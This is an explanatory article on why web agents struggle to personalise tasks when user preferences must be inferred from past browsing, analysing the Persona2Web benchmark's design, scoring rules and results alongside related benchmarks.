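# Why web agents fail to personalise when preferences must be inferred from past behaviour

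## What does it mean for a web agent to personalise?

A web agent is a language model connected to a browser. It reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's plain-language request, such as ordering groceries or booking a dentist. Users tend to keep these requests short, leaving out details such as the brand they always buy or the part of town they can easily reach. A human assistant who had worked with them for years would already know these details. An agent personalises when it fills in the missing details as that user would have.

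Agents can often personalise using records that browsers, shops and booking sites already keep of what people searched for, bought and reserved. But these records don't state the user's preferences explicitly. Several research groups built benchmarks in 2026 to measure how well agents can infer preferences from such records, and found that agents complete far fewer tasks correctly this way than when given a written statement of what the user likes.

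### How a web agent works

The language model that makes the decisions is the agent's backbone model. Around it runs ordinary software that converts each page into a form the model can take in, and converts the model's output into clicks and keystrokes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, wrote the cycle down formally for their test environment, a set of working replica websites that includes a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. At step t the model receives the user's request i, the current page oₜ, and the list of actions it has taken and pages it has seen since the task began. It may write out some reasoning. It then issues one action aₜ, the website changes, and the changed page becomes the observation for the next step. In compressed form, with f for the backbone model:

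aₜ = f(i, oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁, o₁…oₜ₋₁)

The cycle repeats until the model stops or reaches its step limit. A program then checks the outcome, for example by looking for the order that the model was asked to place.

The model can receive the page in several forms. The raw code is complete but long. In *Mind2Web* (2023), by Deng, Gu and colleagues, a collection of tasks on 137 real websites, the average page had 1,135 elements. A screenshot shows the page as a person sees it. Many agents rely on the accessibility tree, which *VisualWebArena* (2024) describes as a simplified representation of the page optimised for assistive technologies (such as screen readers). Each line of the tree gives an element's role and text. The testing software numbers each line, so the model can respond to "[1582] Add to Cart" with the command to click 1582. The agents in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) received both a screenshot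 and a tree. The tree came in a rich version, which marks details such as required fields and pop-up menus, and a shorter version, which takes up less of the model's input.

The agent can act on a preference only through elements like these. If a user likes direct flights, the agent has to find the direct-flights checkbox and tick it.

### Requests with every detail filled in

WebArena and Mind2Web became the most widely used tests of web agents, and both use requests that fix the result but leave the steps open. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues wanted goals that take several actions, such as posting a greeting in a science forum, rather than instructions for a single click. For Mind2Web, Deng and colleagues also told annotators to describe the goal and leave out the steps. But they then compared each description with a recording of the annotator doing the task, and edited 390 of the 2,350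 descriptions to match the recording better. For example, if an annotator had ticked a box for free cancellation, the description had to mention free cancellation.

Much of this is due to scoring, because a program that compares the outcome with a single correct answer works only if the request has one. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which extends WebArena with more tedious tasks, reports that vague instructions in the original often led to reasonable answers being marked as failures. Xue, Qi and colleagues discarded or reworded ambiguous tasks when they assembled the 300 tasks on 136 live websites for *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025).

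Fully specified requests are a sound way to test whether an agent can operate a website, but they leave it nothing to personalise. Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) argue in *Persona2Web* that such requests cannot distinguish agents that understand and apply a user's preferences from agents that only follow instructions. Their benchmark leaves preference details out of the request and supplies a browsing history instead.

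A few WebArena tasks depend on the user's past. One asks when the user last bought shampoo, and the agent has to look through old orders to find the recorded date. To choose which shampoo to buy next, the agent would have to infer the user's preference, because no single order contains the answer, though several orders together may suggest one.

### Stated and implicit preferences

A stated preference is written in the request or in a user profile, a short text that lists the user's preferences. An implicit preference is not written down, so the agent must infer it from the user history, a time-ordered record of past actions such as searches, purchases, bookings and reviews. A request is underspecified when it omits details the agent needs to do the task correctly for this user.

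The formula for the agent's loop includes the agent's own history on the present task, but nothing about the person who set it. *Large Language Models Empowered Personalized Web Agents* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a profile Pᵤ and a sequence of past behaviours Hᵤ for each user u. The agent should use these to infer, for instance, a shopper's price range when the request doesn't give one. The paper's agent calls ready-made functions, such as a shop's search, and does not operate web pages, so it is not strictly a web agent, but the formulation also applies to agents that do. Two people may type the same words on the same site, and the right clicks will differ because Hᵤ differs.

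In an invented example, a user types "Find me a doctor for a check-up next week and book it," and the agent has to use the user's history, Hᵤ, to personalise the booking. The history covers a year and holds about 900 entries, including eleven medical bookings. Of these eleven, ten were made through the same booking site and nine were with women.

The agent must first retrieve the entries relevant to the present task. A search for "doctor" may find some of the eleven but miss others that the site recorded as "dermatology consultation" or "annual physical", and it may also return entries about the vet.

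The next step is preference inference, in which the agent works out from those entries what the user wants in this task. Each entry gives a name, a specialty, a time and a website, but none contains the word "female", so the agent has to notice that nine of the names belong to women and decide that this matters. It may also find that eight of the appointments were before ten in the morning and that all eleven were within two miles of the user's office. Some of these patterns are preferences that should govern the new booking, while others result from the user's working hours or from chance.

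The last step is execution, in which the agent carries out the task on the site using the inferred preference. It opens the booking site, enters the area, filters for female doctors, picks a slot next week and confirms. But if changing the date reloads the results and clears the filter, an agent that does not check the filter again will book the first doctor listed, even if that doctor is a man.

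If the user had asked for "a female doctor" and named the site, the agent would only have needed to execute the request, without retrieval or inference. An agent given a profile that contains the line "prefers female doctors" has slightly more to do, because it must pick out that line from the others, but someone has already inferred the preference.

### Why an action is weaker evidence than a statement

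Even if an agent searches the history perfectly, it may not be able to infer the user's preference. Nine out of eleven bookings with women could reflect a preference for women, or a site on which most of the available doctors are women. If half the available doctors were women, a user who chose without regard to gender would book nine or more women in eleven bookings about 3 per cent of the time, so the record would be fairly strong evidence of a preference. If 70 per cent were women, this would happen 31 per cent of the time, and the record would show little beyond who was available. Both figures assume that the eleven choices were independent, which they may well not be. If seven of the nine bookings were with the same doctor, for example, the user made one choice and kept to it. A list of past bookings also usually omits the doctors the user saw and passed over, so the agent cannot tell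 what share of the available doctors were women.

Researchers on search engines and recommender systems studied this problem, under the name of implicit feedback, long before web agents existed. *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, by Kelly and Teevan, surveyed thirty papers on it in 2003. Reading times and saved pages accumulate without any effort from the user, unlike ratings, but they can be inaccurate. Kelly and Teevan warned that observable behaviour does not necessarily reflect the user's underlying intention. In one of the studies they describe, Morita and Shinoda had eight people read and rate about 8,000 newsgroup articles over six weeks. The readers spent longer on articles that interested them, but saving or copying an article showed no relation to interest. The best rule, a reading-time threshold of 20 seconds, picked out 30 per cent of the interesting articles,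 and 70 per cent of the articles it picked were interesting.

Five years later, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone, described in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. The paper lists reasons why behaviour can be a poor guide to preference. A shopper may buy an item as a gift, and a viewer may be asleep or may watch a programme only because it followed another on the same channel. People also pass over things they have never heard of, cannot afford or cannot get. The recommender therefore separates a user's preference from the system's confidence in it. If r is the number of times a user watched a show, the preference p is 1 when r is above zero and 0 otherwise, while the confidence is c = 1 + αr, with α set at 40 in the experiments. Two full viewings give p = 1 with a confidence of 81. A show the user never watched gives p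 = 0 with a confidence of only 1, so the model is penalised little for getting it wrong. Repeat viewings raise the confidence but not the preference, because a person may watch a fairly good series every week and a favourite film only once.

The problem is worse for web agents. A system like that of Hu and colleagues pools many users' records and offers a list for the user to choose from. The agent in the doctor example has only one person's history and acts on its own interpretation of it, and the user may not learn of a mistake until the confirmation arrives. Stated preferences can also mislead, because tastes change and an old profile may be out of date. But "a female doctor" makes clear which feature of the doctor matters, while the nine bookings leave that uncertain.

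### Browser agents that draw on browsing history

Companies already sell agents that can consult such records. Google's auto browse, for example, lets its assistant Gemini operate the Chrome browser. Google's *The new era of browsing* introduced it for desktop computers and promised that a feature called Personal Intelligence would follow "in the coming months". Android Authority reported in January 2026 that Personal Intelligence combines material from Gmail, Photos and other Google apps with the user's chats and recent history. Android Central's *Google wants Gemini to take over how you browse in Chrome* (2026) reports that users of Chrome on Android can opt in to have Gemini tailor its answers to their hobbies, family details and preferences. *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) announced in August that auto browse is open to paying subscribers on Android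 in the United States.

OpenAI began with its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Its optional "browser memories" let ChatGPT bring back context from sites the user had visited. OpenAI has since retired Atlas and moved the agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex, its agent for coding and other computer work. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set this change for August 2026. Codex can now work in the user's own Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Codex asks for permission each time it needs the browsing history, and the user cannot grant that permission permanently. Relevant entries can then become part of the task's context. Codex also uses saved memories if the user has switched them on.

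ChatGPT on the Mac also offers Computer History, which is off by default. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* describes it as a searchable timeline of activity in the apps and websites the user selects. The sample request in OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* is to find the previous day's planning document, and the one in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* was to find last week's job postings and summarise the trends in them. Both requests ask the system to retrieve something the user has already seen, which doesn't require it to infer what the user would choose.

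## How can an agent be tested on a preference the user never states?

To test whether an agent can infer a preference, a researcher has to know the preference and keep it from the agent. Records of real people rarely allow this because they show what someone bought or booked but, as with the nine bookings out of eleven, not why. For Persona2Web, published in February 2026 and accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim and colleagues first wrote down the preferences of 50 invented users, then had a language model produce a year of online activity to match. The agent can consult the activity but not the preferences, which serve as the answer key.

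### Fifty invented users

Kim and colleagues spread the 50 users evenly over occupations, ages, genders and marital statuses, and removed implausible combinations such as a 16-year-old professor. They started with 144 websites from earlier benchmarks and dropped those that were out of date, restricted access by region or used CAPTCHAs to block automated visitors. The remaining 105 sites cover 21 domains, including groceries, hotels, medical care and online courses. Agents work on the live sites, so pages and stock can change between runs.

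Each user has a profile that lists preferences and habits by domain. For restaurant reservations, the model writing the profile had to include four or five preferences, such as favourite cuisines or a usual price per person, and two or three habits, such as booking weekday business dinners through OpenTable. The agent never sees this profile in the main experiments.

### From a profile to a year of browsing

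The model turned each profile into a history in three steps. It first wrote "event seeds", short descriptions of things that happen to the user in a given month, such as a dinner with colleagues or an exam. Kim and colleagues told it to follow the frequencies in the profile and to leave out brands and website names at this stage.

Next, the model split each event into online actions of five permitted types: searches, site visits, purchases, bookings and reviews. A simple event became one or two actions, and a complicated one became three to eight. The actions were dated before, during and after the event. A dinner might become a search for restaurants, a visit to a page of reviews, a booking, a look at a map and a review written afterwards.

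In the last step, the model filled in the details from the profile. Each finished entry has a time, an action type, a website and an "object", which describes what the user searched for, bought or booked.

This produced about 2,000 entries per user, or five to six a day, so the evidence for any single preference is thin and scattered. In one run that Kim and colleagues show, the agent used purchases in February, May and June to infer that a user prefers hardcover books. Those purchases were mixed in with entries about everything else the user did online.

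Under the instructions for the event seeds, the model also had to cancel roughly one in ten cancellable events. Their entries are harder to interpret because a cancelled booking may still reflect the user's taste, or it may be a choice they came to regret.

No entry contains a sentence like "I prefer quiet excursions". But Kim and colleagues told the model to make the object field extremely specific, so the relevant words often appear there. One entry records the booking of a "small-group, low-activity shore excursion" for two adults. An agent that finds this entry can copy "low-activity" from it, which makes the inference easier than in the doctor example. The agent must still find the right entries among 2,000 and decide whether they reflect a lasting preference.

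Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to search the histories for formatting errors, impossible dates and actions that contradicted the profile, and human annotators reviewed the profiles. The topics of the entries also differ between users, with an average cosine distance of 0.626, where 0 means the same mix of topics and 1 means no overlap. These differences matter because if all the users were alike, an agent could do well by always making the most popular choice.

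Six people then compared the histories with others that a model had written without the three-step procedure. They judged the Persona2Web version more faithful to the user in 88 per cent of comparisons between whole sequences and 98 per cent between single entries. This shows that the procedure improves on a simpler way of inventing histories, but the comparison included no histories of real people. In *PersonaTrail*, a later benchmark, Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) also object that Persona2Web's histories consist of summarised actions. A real browser log would contain the individual clicks, searches and page changes.

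### Three versions of each request

Kim and colleagues began each task with a request that contains every necessary detail, and then removed details from it. At level 0 the request is complete. At level 1 it no longer names the website, and at level 2 it omits the preferences as well. For the doctor booking described earlier, the three versions might read:

| Level | What the request omits | Illustration |
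|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | "On Zocdoc, book a check-up next week with a female doctor, before ten in the morning." |
| 1 | The website | "On my usual site, book a check-up next week with a female doctor, before ten in the morning." |
| 2 | The website and the preferences | "Book a check-up next week with the kind of doctor I prefer, at my usual time." |

The correct outcome is the same at all three levels, so level 0 serves as a control. An agent that fails there has trouble operating the website or following several conditions at once, and reading the history better would not help it. If an agent succeeds at level 0 but fails at level 2, the likely cause is the missing information. Yang and colleagues count 450 requests in the benchmark.

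One of the level 2 requests is "Find sales negotiation courses that match my typical budget and course length limits". It mentions a budget and a maximum length without giving either value, so the agent can tell that both limits exist but not what they are.

### Giving the agent a way to look things up

Ordinary web agents cannot consult a user's history, so Kim and colleagues added this ability to two existing agents, AgentOccam and Browser-Use. AgentOccam shortens each page to the elements it treats as essential, while Browser-Use provides a fuller description. Both received pages as text, without screenshots. AgentOccam also starts each task on the search engine Bing, so it has to choose which website to use.

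The addition has three parts. A planner decides what the agent needs to know about the user and writes it as a question, such as which book format the user prefers. A retriever looks for relevant entries, and a generator uses them to write an answer. Retrieval and preference inference are therefore separate steps, and each leaves a written record that a judge can inspect.

The retriever uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It compares the question with only the action type and object of each entry in the history, and returns up to 20 entries whose similarity exceeds 0.5. The generator receives these entries in full, so a question about where the user buys books can match entries about books, and the generator can find the website in them.

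Kim and colleagues also tried including the time and the website in the comparison. With Qwen3-80B-Instruct as the backbone model, the preference score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.68 to 0.48 when the agent consulted the history during the task, but only from 0.74 to 0.70 when it consulted the history beforehand. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra fields obscuring what an entry is about.

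An agent needs different skills depending on when it consults the history. In the on-demand scheme, it queries the history while it works. For the sales course, the agent first asked which site the user prefers for professional courses and learned that the user had been on Coursera at least nine times. It went there, searched for sales negotiation, and then asked about the budget and length. The answer was under $30 and under ten hours, so the agent opened the duration filter. To work this way, an agent must notice at each step whether it lacks information about the user, and must not guess what is missing.

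In the pre-execution scheme, the agent asks all its questions about the user's history before it opens a website, then rewrites the request to include the answers. One user wanted books in "my usual work category" and "my preferred format". The agent found that this user buys hardcovers on Amazon. The purchases didn't show a work category, but the agent inferred product management from searches for online courses. It then rewrote the request to look on Amazon for hardcover books on product management. The agent cannot return to the history once it starts to navigate, so anything it fails to ask or gets wrong at the start affects the whole task.

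### How the scoring works

The agent in the sales course example found the right website and the right limits, but two of the three courses it recommended teach the design program Canva. Its personalisation was largely correct, yet the results would hardly satisfy the user. Kim and colleagues therefore score personalisation and task completion separately.

The scorer is an LLM judge, a language model that grades an agent's work against written criteria. In this case it is GPT-5-mini. It receives everything the agent did, including its questions to the history and its written reasoning, and awards points as follows:

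| Score | Points for retrieval | Points for use | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Preferences (two per task) | 2.5 each | 2.5 each | 10 |
| Location, added to the preference score on sites that need it | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Intent satisfaction | None | None | 10 |

The agent earns the retrieval points for the website if it asked a suitable question and the right site appeared in one of the answers. It earns the points for use if it then reached that site. Preferences follow the same pattern. Dividing each total by its maximum gives a website score W, a preference score P and an intent score I, each between 0 and 1. A task counts as a success only if all three are perfect:

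success = 1 if W = P = I = 1, and 0 otherwise

Intent satisfaction measures whether the agent did what the user asked, regardless of whether it personalised correctly. An agent earns 10 points for completing a booking or adding an item to the cart. It earns 5 if it found the right item and tried to add it, but the item was out of stock or a CAPTCHA blocked it. This partial credit raises the average intent score, but the task doesn't count as a success without all 10 points. The success rate therefore depends partly on what the live sites have in stock.

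The points for using a preference are easier to earn. The judge awards them if the agent applied the preference correctly in its reasoning or attempted to apply it. This avoids penalising an agent when a website has no suitable filter. But an agent that loses its filter and books a man, as in the doctor example, has also attempted to apply the preference, so it could keep all its preference points. The task could still count as a success, depending on whether the judge treats the man as a "wrong item" when it scores intent satisfaction.

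### Comparing the judge with people

Kim and colleagues tested this scoring method on 50 new requests. An agent built on GPT-4.1 attempted each request twice, once in each history scheme. Human annotators who knew the correct answers compared the two attempts on website, preference and intent, picking the better one or calling a tie on each. The researchers converted the judge's scores into the same kind of verdict and measured how closely these agreed with the annotators' verdicts.

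They repeated this with two more common methods of scoring. One looks at the agent's sequence of actions without the reasoning behind them, and the other looks only at the final action and the reasoning for it. The choice of method made the most difference for preferences:

| What the judge sees | Correlation with people on preference | Same verdict as people on preference |
|---|---|---|
| All actions and reasoning | 0.72 | 88% |
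| All actions | 0.40 | 56% |
| Final action and its reasoning | 0.23 | 46% |

For the website, the three methods were much closer, with correlations of 0.85, 0.77 and 0.80. This makes sense because the address shows which site an agent visited, while a single click on a filter may not reveal why the agent chose it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the agent's reasoning to evaluate personalisation accurately. Their comparison only partly supports this, because the methods also differ in what they score. The full method gives points for both retrieval and use, whereas the other two can check only whether the agent's actions reflect the preference, so some of the full method's advantage may come from the retrieval points. A fairer test would give the judge the agent's reasoning but score only use.

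Three human annotators agreed on 100 per cent of the website verdicts, 92 per cent of the preference verdicts and 81 per cent of the intent verdicts. The language-model judge gave nearly the same average scores when it graded the same runs three times. When two other language models graded the runs, agreement among the three judges was good for website and preference, at 0.74 to 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance. For intent it was 0.68 in one history scheme and 0.62 in the other. Researchers commonly treat alpha values below 0.67 as too low even for tentative conclusions, so the intent score is the least dependable of the three.

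Every run in the human comparison had access to a history, so the comparison provides no evidence about how well the judge scores an agent without one.

### Is the 0 per cent built into the scoring?

Kim and colleagues also ran their agents on level 2 requests without any user history. All ten combinations of agent program and backbone model had a success rate of 0 per cent. The researchers took this to confirm that web agents cannot resolve ambiguous requests without a user history.

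The scoring rules could produce this result on their own. An agent without a history has nothing to retrieve, so it cannot earn any of the retrieval points. Even if it guessed the website and both preferences correctly and completed the task, it would earn only the points for use, and its website and preference scores would each reach only 0.5. Success requires both scores to be 1, so under the rules as written, an agent without a history always fails.

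The reported scores are consistent with this reading. Without a history, the average of the website and preference scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.17, well below the ceiling of 0.5. But agents that guess badly would also score this low even if the rules allowed them to succeed, so the scores do not confirm the reading.

At level 0, where requests are fully stated, the agents averaged 0.97 for website and 0.92 for preference, although Kim and colleagues write that "no retrieval is needed" there. If the judge had withheld the retrieval points whenever an agent did not consult the history, the agents would have needed to consult it almost every time to reach these averages, earning at least 94 per cent of the retrieval points for website and at least 84 per cent for preference.

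They may have done so, since they also had access to the history at level 0 and could have looked up details that the request already contained. Alternatively, the judge may have awarded the retrieval points automatically or left them out of the total. Kim and colleagues do not explain how the judge handled these points at level 0 or in the runs without a history, but they attribute the missing points at level 0 to failures of use, which suggests that the agents lost few or no retrieval points there. If the judge left retrieval points out in both cases, agents without a history could have succeeded, and the 0 per cent is a genuine finding.

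Without a history, even the best-scoring agent would probably get everything right in almost none of the tasks, whether the judge scored retrieval as zero or left it out of the score. That agent, AgentOccam with OpenAI's model o3, scored 0.168. If retrieval was scored as zero, the agent earned about 34 per cent of the points for use. Suppose it had the same 34 per cent chance of getting the website and each of the two preferences right, that these guesses were independent, and that it completed half the tasks, in line with its intent score of 0.503. It would then get everything right in about 2 per cent of tasks (0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.5). If retrieval was left out, the chance of each correct guess falls to 17 per cent and the result to about 0.2 per cent. These are rough estimates, and the true figure could be higher if the easy guesses tend to fall in the same tasks.

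Results from PersonaTrail support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues count a preference task as a success if the agent visits the right site, completes the task and applies the preference, whether or not it scores any points for retrieval. Without a user history, agents with six different backbone models still succeeded in only 0 to 2 per cent of single-website tasks.

An agent is more likely to guess a user's preference correctly when there are fewer possibilities. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a shop, a discussion forum and a map service, using a program that checks only the final result. Without any information about the user, the agents succeeded in 7.3 to 9.2 per cent of 480 tasks. In some tasks, the agent must find out how long a journey will take without being told the means of transport, so an agent that always assumes a car will be right for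 every user who drives.

Kim and colleagues withhold credit for such guesses because they want agents to base their choices on evidence about the user, and an agent that happens to pick the right brand has not shown that it can do this. But a baseline without a history is meant to measure how often guessing is enough, so it has to count correct guesses. The judge could provide that figure by regrading Persona2Web's recorded runs on use and intent alone.

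## How much worse do agents do when a preference is only implied?

On Persona2Web, the best agents completed 13 per cent of tasks when they had to infer the user's preferences from a year of online activity. One of them, built on GPT-4.1, still completed only 27 per cent when it could read the preferences in a written profile. Inference alone may not explain the difference, because with the profile the agent also didn't have to search through some 2,000 entries in the user's history.

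### Success rates with a user history

Kim and colleagues ran AgentOccam and Browser-Use on 150 level 2 requests, which omit both the website and the preferences. They tested each agent with five backbone models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3-80B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the results for Browser-Use. The first figure in each cell is for an agent that consulted the history on demand, and the second is for one that consulted it before execution. Personalisation is the average of the website and preference scores.

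| Backbone model | Success rate | Personalisation (0 to 1) | Intent (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% / 10% | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13% / 13% | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% / 3% | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.28 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3-80B | 3% / 3% | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.30 / 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% / 2% | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.19 / 0.20 |

AgentOccam personalised less well than Browser-Use with every model. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its shortened pages, which may leave out details an agent needs to apply a preference. That is plausible, but the two programs also plan their work differently, and the experiment did not vary the page format alone.

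Thirteen per cent of 150 tasks is only about 20 successes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 20 per cent. The table therefore does not show that o3 did better on demand than before execution. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama is too large to be due to chance.

Newer models have superseded all five. Yang and colleagues later tested two newer models on Persona2Web, using agents that consulted the user's history before execution. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 10.8 per cent of tasks and Qwen3.6-27B in 7.1 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had managed only 3 per cent, though the live websites had changed between the tests. The two newer models are small and inexpensive, so their results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

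### Two agents at 2 per cent

Agents with the same low success rate can have very different weaknesses. Browser-Use with Llama 3.3 70B and AgentOccam with Gemini 2.5 Flash each succeeded in 2 per cent of tasks. Browser-Use, consulting the history before execution, scored 0.68 for personalisation but only 0.20 for intent. It often identified the user's preferences but failed to finish the task. AgentOccam, consulting the history on demand, scored 0.49 for personalisation and 0.40 for intent. It finished about twice as much of the work, but more often for the wrong preferences. Better memory might help AgentOccam with Gemini, while Browser-Use with Llama first needs to operate websites more reliably.

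When there is no history, AgentOccam fills the gaps with generic or random values and carries on, whereas Browser-Use tends to ask the user for clarification and stop. AgentOccam's intent score is therefore roughly twice as high.

Average scores can also hide differences in how often agents succeed. Before execution, Qwen3-80B scored almost the same as GPT-4.1 on personalisation (0.72 against 0.73) and fairly close to it on intent (0.41 against 0.53), but it succeeded in 3 per cent of tasks, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4.1. Success requires full marks, so an agent that applied one of two preferences in every task would have a respectable average but no successes.

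### What happens as the request leaves out more

Kim and colleagues took the three strongest models, o3, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-80B, and ran them on all three versions of each request. Averaged over both agents and both ways of consulting the history, the success rates were:

| Request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Level 0: everything stated | 23.8% |
| Level 1: website omitted | 16.3% |
| Level 2: website and preferences omitted | 7.8% |

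Leaving out the details removes two thirds of the successes. Omitting the website alone accounts for 7.5 of the 16 points lost. Since every entry in the history names its website, finding the user's usual bookshop requires much less interpretation than working out their taste in books. Omitting the preferences as well removes a further 8.5 points, about half of the remaining successes.

In the same figures, 76 in 100 tasks fail even when the request states everything, so an agent with perfect knowledge of the user would still fail most of the benchmark. If those tasks would also fail in the shorter versions, they make up 76 of the 92 failures at level 2.

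Poor use of the stated details explains only some of these failures. Each personalisation error takes at least half off the website score or at least a sixth off the preference score. Given the level 0 averages of 0.97 and 0.92, agents can have made such errors in at most slightly more than half the tasks. Roughly a fifth of all tasks, and probably more, must have failed only because the agent did not complete the job.

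Kim and colleagues found two main reasons why some preferences went unapplied. First, agents given several conditions at once often apply only some of them. In one task, the user wanted an external solid-state drive with a certain capacity and port, within a budget of $120. The agent filtered for 1 to 1.9 terabytes and for a USB connection, but never applied the price limit. Second, agents fail to recognise which page element or moment in the task requires a detail they already have.

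The SSD example does not quite fit the argument it illustrates. The quoted request is for "my usual external SSD capacity, port, and budget", which is level 2 wording, so the agent had to look up the three values before it could use them. The example still shows an agent failing to apply a known preference, but the user had not stated that preference in the request.

More recent models carry out tasks much more reliably. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated iPhone apps and scored whether each agent performed the required operations, regardless of whether its choices suited the user. The agents met between 77.5 and 91.6 per cent of these criteria. Simulated apps are easier to operate than live websites with CAPTCHAs and changing stock, and an agent can meet most criteria without completing the whole task. Even so, the age of the models probably explains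 much of the 76 per cent failure rate at level 0.

### A written profile in place of the history

The comparison between levels changes the request. In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the level 2 requests but replaced the history the agent could consult with the user profile behind it, which states the preferences outright. They ran this version with Browser-Use and two models, and the table shows each score with the history and then with the profile.

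| Model and time of consultation | Success rate | Website | Preference | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, before execution | 13% → 27% | 0.767 → 0.887 | 0.686 → 0.892 | 0.530 → 0.640 |
| GPT-4.1, on demand | 13% → 25% | 0.803 → 0.933 | 0.731 → 0.887 | 0.467 → 0.597 |
| o3, before execution | 10% → 17% | 0.733 → 0.830 | 0.608 → 0.764 | 0.450 → 0.400 |
| o3, on demand | 13% → 15% | 0.743 → 0.890 | 0.568 → 0.682 | 0.530 → 0.617 |

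GPT-4.1 roughly doubled its success rate, gaining 14 and 12 points. Each gain is about 20 extra tasks, more than chance would usually produce between two runs of this size. The gains for o3 are much less certain. Its seven-point gain is about ten tasks, which is borderline, and its two-point gain is three tasks, which could easily be luck.

Kim and colleagues report a change of +0.050 in o3's intent score before execution, but their main results list 0.450 with the history and the profile experiment lists 0.400, a fall of 0.050. The other fifteen changes agree with the main results. The sign is most likely wrong, although 0.400 could also be a misprint for 0.500. If the sign is wrong, the profile did not improve every score in every configuration, contrary to the paper's claim. With the profile, o3 finished slightly less of the work but made fewer mistakes about preferences, which would explain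 how its success rate could still rise.

o3's on-demand score for preference was only 0.682, against 0.887 for GPT-4.1, even though every preference was written down. Reading a preference from a profile requires no inference from behaviour, so o3 must have lost points mainly by not looking preferences up or not acting on them. Some agents would evidently struggle to personalise even if the user's preferences were plainly recorded.

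### Does the gap measure implicitness?

The gap does not by itself confirm that agents must infer the preferences in the history from patterns of behaviour. Kim and colleagues reason that it does, because the profile and the history contain the same information about the user. But the two sources differ in more than whether they state the preferences, and the most important other difference is length.

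A profile has about sixteen short sections, one for each kind of activity, such as restaurant reservations. With the history, the retriever returns at most 20 entries per question, only about 1 per cent of the record. If the entries that reveal the preference are not among those 20, the agent cannot infer it, however well it reasons. The gap therefore reflects both the difficulty of searching a long record and the difficulty of interpreting what the search finds.

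The retriever experiment described earlier suggests that having to search the history can lower scores substantially. Leaving the time and website out of the retriever's comparison raised Qwen3-80B's on-demand preference score by 0.197, even though the history was the same and its preferences were just as implicit. The written profile raised preference scores by less than this in three of four cases, and by 0.206 in the fourth. The models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but better search alone can evidently produce a gain of similar size.

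The claim that both sources hold the same information may also be wrong, because some preferences in a profile may have left few or no traces in the history written from it. The automatic check looks for contradictions with the profile, so it would not catch a missing preference. An agent could read such a preference in the profile but could not infer it from the history.

The histories also contain more explicit preferences than the argument allows, as the "low-activity" excursion showed. Kim and colleagues report that only 3.56 per cent of entries contain a preference value word for word, as evidence that the preferences are implicit. But that is still about 73 entries for an average user, and most of the difficulty with these is finding them.

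Inference may still be hard despite these objections. GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks with the history as with the profile. Misreading the history may well account for much of that gap, but we cannot tell how much from this experiment.

### Separating the search from the inference

A clean test would vary the length of the record and the explicitness of the preferences independently, which gives four conditions. Kim and colleagues ran two of them. The figures are for GPT-4.1 consulting its source before execution:

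| | Little to search | Much to search |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference stated** | Written profile: 27% | Profile statements scattered among 2,000 entries: not run |
| **Preference implied** | Only the relevant entries: not run | Full history: 13% |

The condition at the bottom left would be the most useful. An agent would receive only the entries that bear on the task, in their original form, with no preference stated. The difference between its success rate and the 13 per cent would estimate how much having to search lowers success, and the difference from the 27 per cent would estimate how much having to infer lowers it. The benchmark's data should make this possible, because the generating model wrote each entry for a particular kind of activity. The condition at the top right would provide a check, since failure there would mean the agent had not found a preference that was already stated.

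Even when an agent is given a user's profile, it must find the relevant preference in it. On AdaptArena, Shin and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's success rate was about 15 percentage points higher when it was given only the preference a task needed than when it was given the user's complete profile.

A long record can also sharply lower an agent's success rate when there is no preference to infer. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split web tasks into two parts, with the second depending on a detail from the first. An agent might look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near the same airport. They inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4 per cent of tasks with nothing inserted and in 2.7 per cent when the record reached 150,000 tokens (the word fragments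 that models process). OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 46.2 to 21.2 per cent. Across all lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right website in 72 per cent of runs, and agents that failed in this way usually carried on with the last unrelated task.

The size of that loss does not carry over to Persona2Web, because Chung and colleagues put the whole record in the model's input, while Persona2Web's retriever passes on a few entries at a time. In Persona2Web, a long history hurts performance mainly because the retriever misses relevant entries.

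Yang and colleagues came closest to running the missing condition, on their own benchmark, PersonaTrail. They gave agents the browsing sessions relevant to each task as raw logs of clicks and page visits, without any statement of the preference. They then compared the results with those of agents that had to retrieve parts of the same logs with an embedding model:

| Tasks and model | Agent searches the logs | Agent receives the relevant sessions |
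|---|---|---|
| One website, Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% | 84.5% |
| One website, Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 72.2% |
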